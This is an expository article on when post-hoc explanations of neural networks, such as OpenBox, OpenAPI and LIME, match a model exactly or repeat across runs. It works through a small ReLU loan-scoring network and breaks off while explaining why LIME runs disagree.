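# Guarantees of exactness and repeatability for post-hoc explanations of neural networks

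## What does it mean for an explanation to be exact or repeatable?

A post-hoc explanation describes why a trained machine-learning model made a particular prediction, and is produced afterwards without changing the model. It is needed when the model is too complicated to read. Suppose a bank trains a neural network on past loans and uses it to score new applicants. If an applicant is refused because of the score and asks why, nobody at the bank can answer by looking at the thousands of numbers the network learned in training. So the bank runs a second program, an explainer, which probes the network and returns something a person can understand, such as the features that counted most, a rule, a short formula, or a changed application that would have been approved (a counterfactual explanation).

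In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must by law send the applicant a notice listing the principal reasons. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, both the regulation and the purposes behind it require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. A plausible list from an explainer does not guarantee that they do. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes this objection to LIME and SHAP, two widely used explainers, arguing that a customer who challenges their output is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with different logic. The paper's claim that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output is too sweeping, because for some networks and some explainers there are proofs that the explanation agrees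 with the model, although it is harder to determine how much those proofs cover.

A bank could also avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer such models where feasible, but they note that many modern models have no known readable form, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

### A network small enough to check by hand

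Most of the proofs concern networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the total. The unit is on if the total is positive and off if it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a single linear formula, so it is called piecewise linear. A linear region is a set of inputs that produce the same pattern of hidden units on and off.

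Here is a loan network with two inputs and two such units. The inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1 and could represent rescaled income and savings.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- f = 2·h1 − h2 − 0.5

The bank approves the loan when the score f is above 0. For an applicant at (0.8, 0.6), the first unit gives h1 = 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 and the second gives h2 = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the bank approves.

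Anyone who can see these three formulas has full access to the model. Someone with black-box access, which is what outside auditors usually have, can only submit values of x1 and x2 and read the output.

Now suppose an explainer with black-box access offers a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network, with the formula g = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.7. The applicant would conclude from it that income and savings count equally. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the network's on stated inputs, and five inputs are enough to show how hard this idea is to make precise.

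| Applicant (x1, x2) | Network f | Surrogate g | Same score | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| (0.9, 0.7) | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| (0.7, 0.5) | −0.3 | −0.3 | yes | yes |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| (0.9, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.1 | no | no |

The surrogate's fidelity is three out of five on scores and four out of five on decisions. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) instead defines faithfulness as the share of nearby points at which the surrogate and the model differ by less than a tolerance the user picks. With a tolerance of 0.25, this surrogate's faithfulness is five out of five, even though it predicts approval for the last applicant, whom the bank refuses.

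An explanation is exact if it has perfect fidelity to the network on every input in a stated region, including untested inputs. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) observe that a simple surrogate is not guaranteed to imitate a much more complex model successfully. Their method, OpenBox, instead computes linear formulas equivalent to the network.

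Short of exactness, the choice of test can decide the verdict. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for explanations that give each feature a weight. Shift the input x by some amount I, use the weights φ to predict how far the score should move, compare that with how far it does move, square the gap, and average over the shifts one has chosen to try:

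infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

An explanation's infidelity, where 0 is perfect, can depend on how an auditor moves the features, even when the formula, network and applicant stay the same. For example, one explanation of the decision at (0.8, 0.6) uses the surrogate's weights, (2, 2), and a second uses (0, 2), so that income does not matter. One auditor moves income and savings up together by 0.1, or down together by 0.1. The score moves by 0.4 each time, as the first explanation predicts, so the first explanation's infidelity is 0 and the second's is 0.04. Another auditor moves the features in opposite directions, again by 0.1. The score now moves by 0.2, as the second explanation predicts, while the first predicts no movement, so the second explanation's infidelity is 0 and the first's is 0.04.

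Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar reversal between published criteria. They compare infidelity with sufficiency, which asks whether the selected features support the prediction on their own, and comprehensiveness, which asks how far the score drops when those features are deleted. Any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" doesn't specify what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim or how to combine the results, so an auditor has to justify those choices from the setting. That seems right for partial fidelity. The choices matter less when an explanation is exact, because a linear formula that equals the network throughout a region has zero infidelity for every shift that stays inside the region.

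### Four properties that share a few names

People who call an explanation faithful or stable may mean any of four properties: exactness, repeatability, consistency, or validity after a model update. Repeatability means that running the explainer again on the same input, model and settings gives the same explanation. Consistency means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Validity after a model update means that an explanation given before the update is still true of the updated network.

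Researchers disagree on what "stability" and "consistency" mean. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), "stability" means that repeated calls under the same conditions give equal explanations. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) introduces stability as similarity under changes to the input, the training data or the model's hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training), but measures it over ten runs on an unchanged example. Chu and colleagues use "consistency" for similar explanations of similar inputs, while in *BayLIME* (2020) the word refers to repeated runs. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, also use "consistency" for repeated runs and call the similarity of explanations for similar inputs "continuity". In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta,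 Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) call an explainer consistent if any two inputs that receive the same explanation also receive the same prediction, which has more to do with fidelity than with repeatability or continuity.

LIME fits its surrogate to fresh random samples on each run, so its explanation can change even when the model and input stay the same. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) therefore measures this run-to-run variation first, then alters the input text to see how much more the explanations change. Without that baseline, an experimenter who changes a word and gets a different explanation cannot tell whether the edit caused the difference.

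An explanation can perfectly satisfy some of the four properties and still fail another. An explainer that told everybody "This bank's decisions depend on income alone" would be perfectly repeatable and consistent, and no update would change its text. The text would still be false, because an applicant with the same income of 0.8 but savings of 0.5 has a score of −0.2 and gets no loan. Yeh and colleagues note more generally that a "trivial constant explanation" has the lowest sensitivity, their measure of how much an explanation changes under small changes to the input. People may well accept such texts. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues borrow the word "placebic" for explanations that convey no information. They start from a finding in social psychology that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a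 justification, even an empty one.

An explainer can just as easily be exact without being repeatable. At (0.8, 0.6), raising income by 0.1 lifts the score by 0.1, and raising savings by 0.1 lifts it by 0.3. An explainer that reports one of these facts at random is always correct, but its answer can change from run to run. Exactness can also require different explanations for nearly identical applicants, if a unit switches on between them and makes the network treat them differently.

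An update to the network can make part of an explanation false and leave the rest true. Suppose the bank tightens its policy by changing the constant in f from −0.5 to −0.65. The applicant's score falls to −0.05, so the approval becomes a refusal. "Your score is high enough" is no longer true, but "Another 0.1 of savings would add 0.3 to your score" still is, because the change lowered every score by the same amount.

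Requiring an explanation to stay valid after a model is updated is weaker than requiring the same explanation from every model. Some evaluation frameworks ask for similar explanations from different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can reach the same prediction by quite different reasoning. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) instead counts an explanation as robust only if different methods agree on it and if distinct models, or distinct cases, get distinct explanations. The second condition rules out the fixed text, but as worded it probably also rules out some correct explanations. Two networks might differ only in how they treat applicants with very low incomes, and then a correct account of the decision at (0.8, 0.6) would be identical for both.

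Stability and faithfulness are still related in practice. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over a small neighbourhood of the input lowers its sensitivity and, when the averaging is restrained, its infidelity as well. The restraint matters because an explainer with zero sensitivity gives the same explanation for every input. Stability is reasonable to want in an explainer already known to track the model, but it is poor evidence that an explainer does so.

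### What to ask of a guarantee

Explainability papers often don't state clearly what an explanation is supposed to achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 such papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 56% of the papers as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining their explanatory goal. Only 25 of the model's answers were checked against a human reading, and 88% of those matched. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. The value of a guarantee from a paper or vendor depends mostly on the answers to four questions.

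The first question about a guarantee of exactness or repeatability is which model it covers. Chu and colleagues define their problem for a fixed network whose structure and parameters stay constant, so their results do not extend to a later version of that network. Similarly, a theorem about ReLU networks does not automatically apply to other kinds of network. A guarantee also depends on the access it assumes, since an auditor with black-box access cannot use a method that needs the weights.

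A claim of exactness also depends on which inputs it covers. Agreement at one point shows almost nothing, since the constant in any linear surrogate can be adjusted to match the network there, as the −2.7 in g does for the applicant at (0.8, 0.6). Agreement throughout a region shows much more, provided the region's boundaries are stated. Many guarantees are instead averages over a distribution of inputs, so they depend on the distribution chosen. If applicants came only from the first three rows of the table, for example, g would have perfect fidelity. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that users may have to reassess faithfulness in each setting. In their example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

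Readers most easily misunderstand claims about certainty, because a single sentence can contain two different probabilities. A rule may hold for 95% of applicants, for example. If that figure was estimated from a sample, the sample may have been unrepresentative, and a careful statement also bounds that risk, for instance at 1%. An exact result needs neither number, but a certificate, which is a proved statement that an explanation meets some quality threshold, may need both.

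Last, a claim of exactness should specify whether the surrogate matches the network's decision, its score or its inner workings. The table shows a surrogate that matches the network's decision at (0.6, 0.8) but not its score, which is harmless if the applicant only wants to know the outcome and misleading if she wants to know how close she came. Even matching the score for every applicant doesn't guarantee a match with the inner workings. Suppose we replace the second unit of the loan network with ReLU(x2 − x1) and compute the score as 2·h1 + (x2 − x1) − ReLU(x2 − x1) − 0.5. The new network gives every possible applicant the same score as the original, but at (0.8, 0.6) its second unit is off, while the original's is on. A surrogate that exactly matches one network's output therefore matches the other's too, but an explanation that mentions the second unit can be true of only one of them.

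*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) extends the same argument to the relationship between a model and the phenomenon it predicts. Two models can both predict a phenomenon perfectly even if only one of them shares the phenomenon's structure. A scientist cannot tell which of the two she has from the model's accuracy and a perfectly faithful explanation of it alone. In the bank's case, an exact explanation of the network would show how income and savings affect the score, but not whether they have anything to do with repaying a loan.

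## When can a local linear explanation match the network exactly?

The loan network follows a single linear formula until one of its hidden units switches on or off. An explainer that finds this formula and the borders of the region where it holds therefore has an exact explanation. This is true for every ReLU network, however deep, and the proof also shows how to compute the formula.

### Multiplying out the layers

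Both hidden units are on for the applicant at (0.8, 0.6). A unit that is on passes its total through unchanged, so for this applicant we can delete the two ReLUs and simplify:

f = 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) − 0.5 = x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5

Savings therefore count three times as much as income. The surrogate g from the previous section, which weights them equally, gives this applicant the right score for the wrong reasons. Repeating the exercise for the other combinations of states gives four formulas in all:

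| h1 | h2 | Applicants | Formula for f |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | −x1 + x2 − 0.5 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | −0.5 |

The borders are the two diagonals of the square of possible applicants, so each region is a triangle covering a quarter of the square. Equal weights for income and savings are correct only on the other side of the line x1 = x2 from our applicant.

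Chu and colleagues carry out the same simplification for a network of any depth. Whatever state a unit is in, its output is r·z + t, where z is its total and the slope r and intercept t depend only on the state. For ReLU, r is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and t is always 0. Now let z stand for all the totals in one layer, and let W and b be the weights and constants leading to the next. The next layer's totals are

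z′ = W(r∘z + t) + b = W̃z + b̃

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, W̃ is W with each column multiplied by the slope of the unit it comes from, and b̃ = Wt + b. This is linear in z. Substituting one layer into the next, all the way back to the input, leaves a single formula Ŵx + b̂ for the output scores.

The substitution also gives the shape of the region. As long as the states stay fixed, every hidden unit's total is a linear formula in x, so the condition that a unit is on is a linear inequality, which confines x to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. So if two applicants share a pattern of states, every applicant on the line between them shares it too.

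The border of a later unit is flat within each region formed by the earlier layers, but bends where it crosses from one region into the next. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows an example with two inputs. Three first-layer units form seven regions, and the border of one second-layer unit splits six of them, making thirteen in total.

The inequalities also show how far an applicant's features can change before the formula stops being exact. A unit's total changes by at most the largest feature change times the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights. At (0.8, 0.6), the total of h1 is 0.4 and its weights sum to 2 in absolute value, so h1 cannot switch until some feature has changed by 0.2. The total of h2 is 0.2 and its weights also sum to 2 in absolute value, so its limit is 0.1. The formula x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 is therefore exact in a square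 of half-width 0.1 around the applicant. The square touches the border at the corner (0.7, 0.7), where the formulas on both sides give 0.3. A wider square would require tolerating some error, as probabilistic certificates do.

### OpenBox and its experiments

OpenBox is a program that performs this calculation, given the network's weights. It runs the input through the network, records the states, multiplies out the layers and returns the linear formula with the inequalities that bound its region. This takes little computation. For a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 2 units and 2 outputs, Chu and colleagues' formulas for the amount of computation give 6,288 multiplications for the states and 15,700 for the linear formula. The computation needed to explain one input does not depend on how many other regions the network has.

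To describe the whole network, OpenBox collects the formulas of all regions that contain training inputs, and adds another whenever an input falls in a new region. Until they cover every region, these formulas are equivalent to the network only on the regions they cover.

Chu and colleagues tested it on networks of that size, trained to separate pairs of categories in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing. With 10 hidden units there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of states. The researchers report 78 for the network that separates ankle boots from bags and 23 for the one that separates coats from pullovers. These are probably counts of only the regions that contain pictures, because eight first-layer units with no special alignment already cut a 784-dimensional space into 2⁸ = 256 regions, though many of those may contain no valid picture.

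Chu and colleagues then compared OpenBox with LIME, whose surrogate is also a linear formula, on 600 test pictures from each pair. LIME's predicted probabilities were somewhat off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox matched the network on every picture, but this follows from the algebra, so the comparison is mainly a check on the code. In a more informative test, they blanked out the pixels with the largest weights, and the network's predictions moved further when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME. Blanking pixels can push a picture out of its region, where the theorem no longer applies, so this is some evidence that the exact weights remain useful a little outside that region.

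### Where neighbours get different explanations

Inside a region, consistency is automatic because every input gets the same formula. Repeatability is also automatic, because two linear formulas that agree throughout a region with some width in every direction must be identical. Any explainer that reports a linear formula exact over the region must therefore always return the same one. The explainer in the previous section that reported one true fact at random could give different answers because neither fact was a complete formula.

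Exact explanations can differ substantially for two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a border between linear regions. For example, an applicant at (0.71, 0.70) scores 0.31 and gets the weights (1, 3), while another at (0.70, 0.71) scores 0.32 and gets (2, 2). This happens because a ReLU network's slopes can change abruptly at a border, even though its score is continuous there. Averaging the two sets of weights would make the explanations more consistent, but they would be wrong for both applicants.

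Chu and colleagues measured how often this happens by pairing each test picture with its nearest neighbour and computing the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 when the weights are proportional. OpenBox scored 1 for about half the pictures. LIME, which fits every picture separately, scored significantly lower throughout. So the interpretation is fully "exact and consistent", in the words of the paper's title, only for neighbours that share a region. About half of these pictures evidently did not share one with their nearest neighbour, even in a network with 10 hidden units.

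An exact formula can also mislead applicants if it is given without the borders of the region where it holds. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant at (0.3, 0.4) with a score of −0.5. Both units are off, so the exact formula is just −0.5 and both weights are zero. Small changes to her income or savings would make no difference, but the bank does consider them, since enough of both would get her the loan. For an applicant at (0.6, 0.3), the formula is −x1 + x2 − 0.5, so earning a little more would lower his score. This is true only until his income reaches 0.7, where h1 switches on and the weight on income changes from −1 to 1.

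### Recovering the formula from queries alone

An outside auditor cannot record the states of hidden units, but can still recover the formula provided the service returns probabilities and not just decisions. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, using a method called OpenAPI.

Classifiers usually finish with softmax, a function that turns the scores of the classes into probabilities that sum to 1. Softmax is not linear, but it is easy to undo. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their scores, and inside a region this difference is linear:

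ln(y_c / y_c′) = D·x + B

Here D is the difference between the two classes' weights and B is the difference between their constants. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and each query supplies one equation. The auditor could therefore query the input itself and d random points near it, then solve for D and B. But the d + 1 equations have a solution whether or not the points share a region, so she could not tell whether the solution was correct.

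OpenAPI adds one more query and accepts a formula if it fits all d + 2 points. If no single formula fits, some point must have come from another region, so OpenAPI halves the width of the box around the input and draws new points.

Suppose the log-ratio for the loan network is the score f, and the auditor starts with a square of half-width 0.2 around the applicant at (0.8, 0.6). She draws (0.9, 0.6), which scores 0.2, and (0.7, 0.75), which scores 0.4. Together with the applicant's score of 0.1, these give weights of 1 for income and about 2.67 for savings. The second weight is wrong because (0.7, 0.75) is on the other side of the line x1 = x2 from the applicant. Her extra query at (0.8, 0.7) exposes the error, since the fitted formula predicts about 0.37 but the network returns 0.4. She halves the square and draws (0.85, 0.6), (0.8, 0.65) and (0.75, 0.65), which score 0.15, 0.25 and 0.2.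 The formula x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 now fits the applicant's point and all three new ones.

Cong and colleagues prove that a formula accepted in this way is correct "with probability 1". A point from a region with a different formula could pass the test only by landing on the surface where the two formulas agree, and a random draw from a box has zero probability of doing so. This guarantee is much stronger than the usual statistical one because it has no margin of error, and two runs with different random points return the same weights.

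But the theorem covers only the formula, not the region where it holds. OpenAPI also returns the size of its final box, but the formula can fail in part of that box. In the square of half-width 0.2, for example, one eighth of the area lies across the line x1 = x2. Three random points all miss that eighth about two times in three, and OpenAPI then stops at once with the right formula and a box that extends past the line. An auditor who needs the region's borders has to look for them separately. OpenAPI also recovers only the differences between classes' weights, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

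Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on networks with 484 hidden units and ten classes, trained on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used OpenBox to get the true weights, and OpenAPI came closest to these among the black-box methods. It needed an average of 10.3 and 10.8 rounds on the two datasets. By the tenth round, the box has shrunk to a half-width of 1/512 of the pixel range. Each round uses 785 new queries, so one explanation takes about 8,000. This could be impractical if a service charges per query or limits the query rate.

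The proof also assumes perfect arithmetic. If the bank's service rounded its probabilities to two decimals, it would report 0.52 and 0.55 for the scores 0.1 and 0.2, and the auditor would compute a weight of about 1.2 for income instead of 1. Shrinking the box makes the error worse, because the differences she measures shrink while the rounding stays the same. Cong and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with ordinary floating-point numbers. When the network was almost certain of its answer, tiny changes to the picture hardly altered the output, and all the methods they tested lost accuracy at a distance of 10⁻⁸. But at a larger fixed distance of 10⁻⁴, one rival method still had sample points in another region for 0.5% of the clothing pictures and 1% of the digits. In practice, a program can only check that a formula fits to within some tolerance, so it could fail to detect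 points from a neighbouring region with nearly the same slopes.

OpenBox is less sensitive to rounding, but rounding can still change its explanation. Most computers calculate 7 × 0.1 as 0.7000000000000001. If an applicant's income is calculated this way and her savings are entered as 0.7, then x1 > x2 and OpenBox gives the weights (1, 3). If both figures were entered as 0.7, it would give (2, 2), even though her score would be the same to fifteen decimal places.

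### How many regions there are

Explaining one input requires only the linear region that contains it, but checking a claim about the whole network, such as that no applicant loses points by saving more, requires every region. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates a result that Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014: the number of regions a network can have grows polynomially with its width and exponentially with its depth.

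Gaines and Bi counted the regions of small trained networks. With 5 inputs and 16 units per layer, a network with one hidden layer had about 6,900 regions, two layers gave 269,000, three gave 1.8 million and four gave 5 million. The four-layer count is far below the 2⁶⁴ patterns that 64 units could form in principle, but it is still many formulas for a network with 5 inputs. For a network with 8 inputs and 128 units, trained on California house prices, they stopped the search at 8 million regions, before the list was complete.

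Faster programs have since made it possible to list more regions. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, needed every region to prove that certain control systems settle to a steady state. Their program listed 6.3 million regions of a network with 8 inputs in under 16 minutes on a 64-core processor, while two earlier tools hit the one-hour time limit. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case, and 8 inputs is far fewer than the 784 pixels of a small picture. These lists also depend on numerical tolerances. Yarbrough and colleagues skip any region too thin to hold a ball of some minimum size, and Gaines and Bi slightly relax the inequalities to avoid rounding errors.

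Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting a network's linear regions is intractable even with one hidden layer, under standard assumptions of complexity theory. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. An auditor therefore cannot rely on an efficient general method to check whether one linear formula explains every decision of such a network.

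Stargalla and colleagues also found six conflicting definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some separate inputs by the states of the hidden units, as OpenBox does, and others only by the function the network computes. In one of their examples, a network with six hidden units has seven regions by states and three by function. The discrepancy matters little for explanations. OpenBox may list the same formula for several regions, but crossing from one of these regions to another doesn't change the explanation.

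The size of the regions matters more to someone explaining a single decision, but less is known about it. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel picture. In their experiments, regions containing training data tended to exceed this average limit. A region with many neighbours has many borders across which the explanation can change, though it isn't necessarily small. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites a more encouraging experiment by Humayun and colleagues. Late in training, the number of regions near the data dropped significantly, and the network became harder to fool with small malicious changes. If this is typical, long training would tend to make exact formulas apply to a larger area around the inputs people care about.

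### Formulas too long to read

A formula with 784 weights is much harder to read than one with two. Chu and colleagues display the weights as pictures, but they admit that the pictures for coats and pullovers are cluttered. They got much clearer pictures, highlighting collars and shoulders, by training a network whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary network.

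That is a good reason to train networks this way, but it does not help explain a network already in use, because the clear picture describes a different model. The constrained network was also close to a single linear classifier, with more than 98% of the training pictures in one region. The alternative is to keep the original network and report only, say, its ten largest weights. This shorter list is readable but no longer reproduces the score.

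Even the full formula is exact only for the score. Suppose the bank converts scores to probabilities of approval. Adding 0.1 to income raises the score by 0.1 everywhere in our applicant's region. Because the conversion is curved, this raises the probability by 2.5 percentage points at (0.8, 0.6) but by only 2.0 points at (0.9, 0.85). An explanation that gave a single fixed gain in probability would therefore be wrong for some applicants in the region.

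### Networks that curve

Piecewise linear networks were the mainstream in 2019, and Cong and colleagues cited the well-known image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet as examples. The theorem does not cover most of today's large language models. These are transformers, which use attention to determine how much each word draws on the others. Attention relies on softmax in the middle of the network, where taking logarithms of the output cannot undo it. Many of these models also replace ReLU with smooth activation functions, which no linear formula matches exactly over any interval, however short.

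Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless obtains linear formulas for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Golden freezes every nonlinear part of the calculation at its value for the given text. For example, Swish, a smooth activation function, multiplies its input x by a factor sigmoid(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the factor is 0.88, so Golden replaces the function with 0.88·x. Doing the same for attention and the other nonlinear parts gives a linear formula for the whole model. This formula reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at ordinary precision and about one in a thousand at half precision.

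Golden's formula is exact at a single point, and Golden states that this exactness does not extend to nearby inputs. The formula also gives the wrong slope at that point. If x rises from 2 to 2.1, Swish rises by 0.109, but the frozen formula predicts 0.088. In a ReLU network, the formula that reproduces the output also predicts the effect of small changes. Golden's formula is better understood as an account of how the model produced one particular output, with the attention pattern taken as given. It cannot be used to predict what would have happened if the text had been different.

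The formula is also very large. For a model with 3 billion parameters, it contains a table of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, more than 9 million, for each word or word fragment in the text. Golden found that a few directions in each table account for most of its effect, and that many of these correspond to recognisable words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge", "Marin" and "most", which was the model's predicted next word. Keeping only those directions makes the formula readable, but it is then approximate, as with the ten largest pixels.

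Another approach is to ask how far a transformer is from being piecewise linear. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) study a limiting case in which each word draws only on the highest-scoring word instead of a blend of words. The space of inputs to attention then divides into flat-sided cells, one for each possible highest-scoring word, like the regions of a ReLU network. The maximum number of regions grows as the text length raised to a power that increases with the number of layers. Ignoring constants, a transformer with two layers of eight attention operations each could have up to roughly 10⁴⁸ regions for a 1,000-word text.

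Real attention always blends, but Su and Liu prove that the same candidates still get the most weight, and that the error from ignoring the blend shrinks exponentially with distance from a border. With two candidates, for example, the lower-scoring one gets 0.7% of the weight when the gap between their scores is five times the softmax temperature (the setting that controls how much attention blends), and 0.005% when the gap is ten times the temperature. The theory therefore bounds the error of a simpler description of a transformer, and the bound is weakest near the borders, where two words have almost equal scores.

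## What does a fitted surrogate such as LIME guarantee?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) keeps whichever formula best fits its samples, even if the fit is poor, whereas OpenAPI discards a formula that does not fit. LIME therefore gives an answer for any model that accepts queries, including transformers and models that are not neural networks, but it does not guarantee that its formula matches the model anywhere. The theorems about LIME mostly concern the fitting, namely which formula it approaches as the number of samples grows and how far a single run is likely to stray from that formula.

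### How LIME builds an explanation

To explain a decision about an input x, LIME generates many altered versions of x and queries the model for the score of each. It then weights these samples by their closeness to x and looks for the linear formula g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the samples z. The weight π(z) is typically exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and x, and σ is the kernel width. A small σ gives weight almost only to the closest samples. Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated formulas. The ridge penalty grows with the squares of the coefficients, so it pulls them towards zero. Another option limits g to a fixed number of features, so that the explanation, which consists of g's coefficients, is short enough to read.

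For a table of numbers such as income and savings, LIME alters the numbers. By default, it draws them from a normal distribution with the same spread as the training data, according to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019). For a picture, LIME divides the image into regions called super-pixels and hides a random selection of them behind a reference value, such as black or the region's average colour. The explanation gives each region one coefficient.

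Only the samples are random. Users choose the kernel width, the penalty, the number of features, the reference value and the division into regions, though they often keep the defaults.

### The formula that the fit approaches

Suppose we run LIME on the loan applicant at (0.8, 0.6), with no penalty and equal weights, and draw samples evenly from a square around that point. Wherever x1 + x2 is above 1, the first hidden unit is on and the score is

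f = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 − h2

The fit reproduces the linear part exactly, so it only has to approximate h2. This equals x1 − x2 on the applicant's side of the line x1 = x2 and 0 on the other side. If income and savings vary independently and equally widely in the samples, the best linear approximation to h2 is b·(x1 − x2) plus a constant, where

b = Cov(h2, x1 − x2) / Var(x1 − x2)

LIME's weights for income and savings therefore approach (2 − b, 2 + b), where b always lies between 0 and 1. These are the exact weights for the applicant's own region, (1, 3), when b = 1, and for the region across the line, (2, 2), when b = 0. For values of b in between, they are a weighted average of the two.

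In a square of half-width 0.1, which stays within the applicant's region, b is 1 and LIME finds the exact weights. In a square of half-width 0.2, which crosses the line, integration gives b = 0.906 and weights of about (1.09, 2.91), which are not the network's weights for any applicant in the square. The formula also gives the applicant a score of 0.092 instead of 0.1. Taking more samples does not remove these errors, because the fit converges to these values.

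For normally distributed samples there is an even simpler rule, which also covers samples with x1 + x2 below 1. Each hidden unit contributes its usual slope, multiplied by the share of samples that switch it on. The income weight is then 2·p1 − p2 and the savings weight is 2·p1 + p2, where p1 and p2 are the shares for the two units. Here are the results for samples centred on the applicant:

| Standard deviation of samples | p1 | p2 | Income weight | Savings weight |
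|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 92.1% | 1.07 | 2.92 |
| 0.2 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 1.08 | 2.60 |
| 0.3 | 82.7% | 68.1% | 0.97 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 71.4% | 61.1% | 0.82 | 2.04 |

If the bank's applicants filled the square evenly, the spread of the training data would be about 0.3. With its default setting, LIME would then understate the effect of savings by more than a fifth, no matter how many samples it drew.

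Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in models built from decision trees. They made artificial data with eight features, in which a tree splits the inputs into six groups and a different linear rule applies in each. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each group, keeping three features per run. LIME mostly picked the features that the tree splits on, and in several groups it picked these over the features in the local rule. For one input, they made the sampling ten times narrower, and LIME then picked the three features that mattered locally.

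A narrower neighbourhood is not always better, because the explanation then applies to fewer inputs. The formula with weights (1, 3) is exact for our applicant, but it predicts a score of 0.5 for the applicant at (0.6, 0.8), whose actual score is 0.3. In the square of half-width 0.2, every linear formula is off by at least 0.075 somewhere. A formula with weights (1.25, 2.75) and a suitable constant is never off by more than that there, but its weights are wrong for the applicant in the middle.

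Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju generalised this trade-off in their no-free-lunch theorem for explainability. If no formula of the permitted kind fits the model everywhere, then any formula that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other. No local approximation method can therefore be the best on every neighbourhood. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) cite the theorem in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* as a reason not to expect any explainer to perform best on all datasets and models. A claim that one explainer is more faithful than another needs to state the neighbourhood it applies to.

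### Why two runs disagree

LIME uses a finite number of samples, so each run approximates the limiting formula. We can see this in runs of only four samples each, again in the square of half-width 0.2 and without a penalty.

Suppose the first run happens to draw the four corners of the square. The scores there are 0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.7, and the best fit has weights (1.25, 2.75). The second run draws the midpoints of the four sides, where the scores are 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and −0.5, and the best fit has weights (1, 3). The network, the applicant and the settings are the same in both runs, but the weight on income is 25% higher in the first explanation than in the second.

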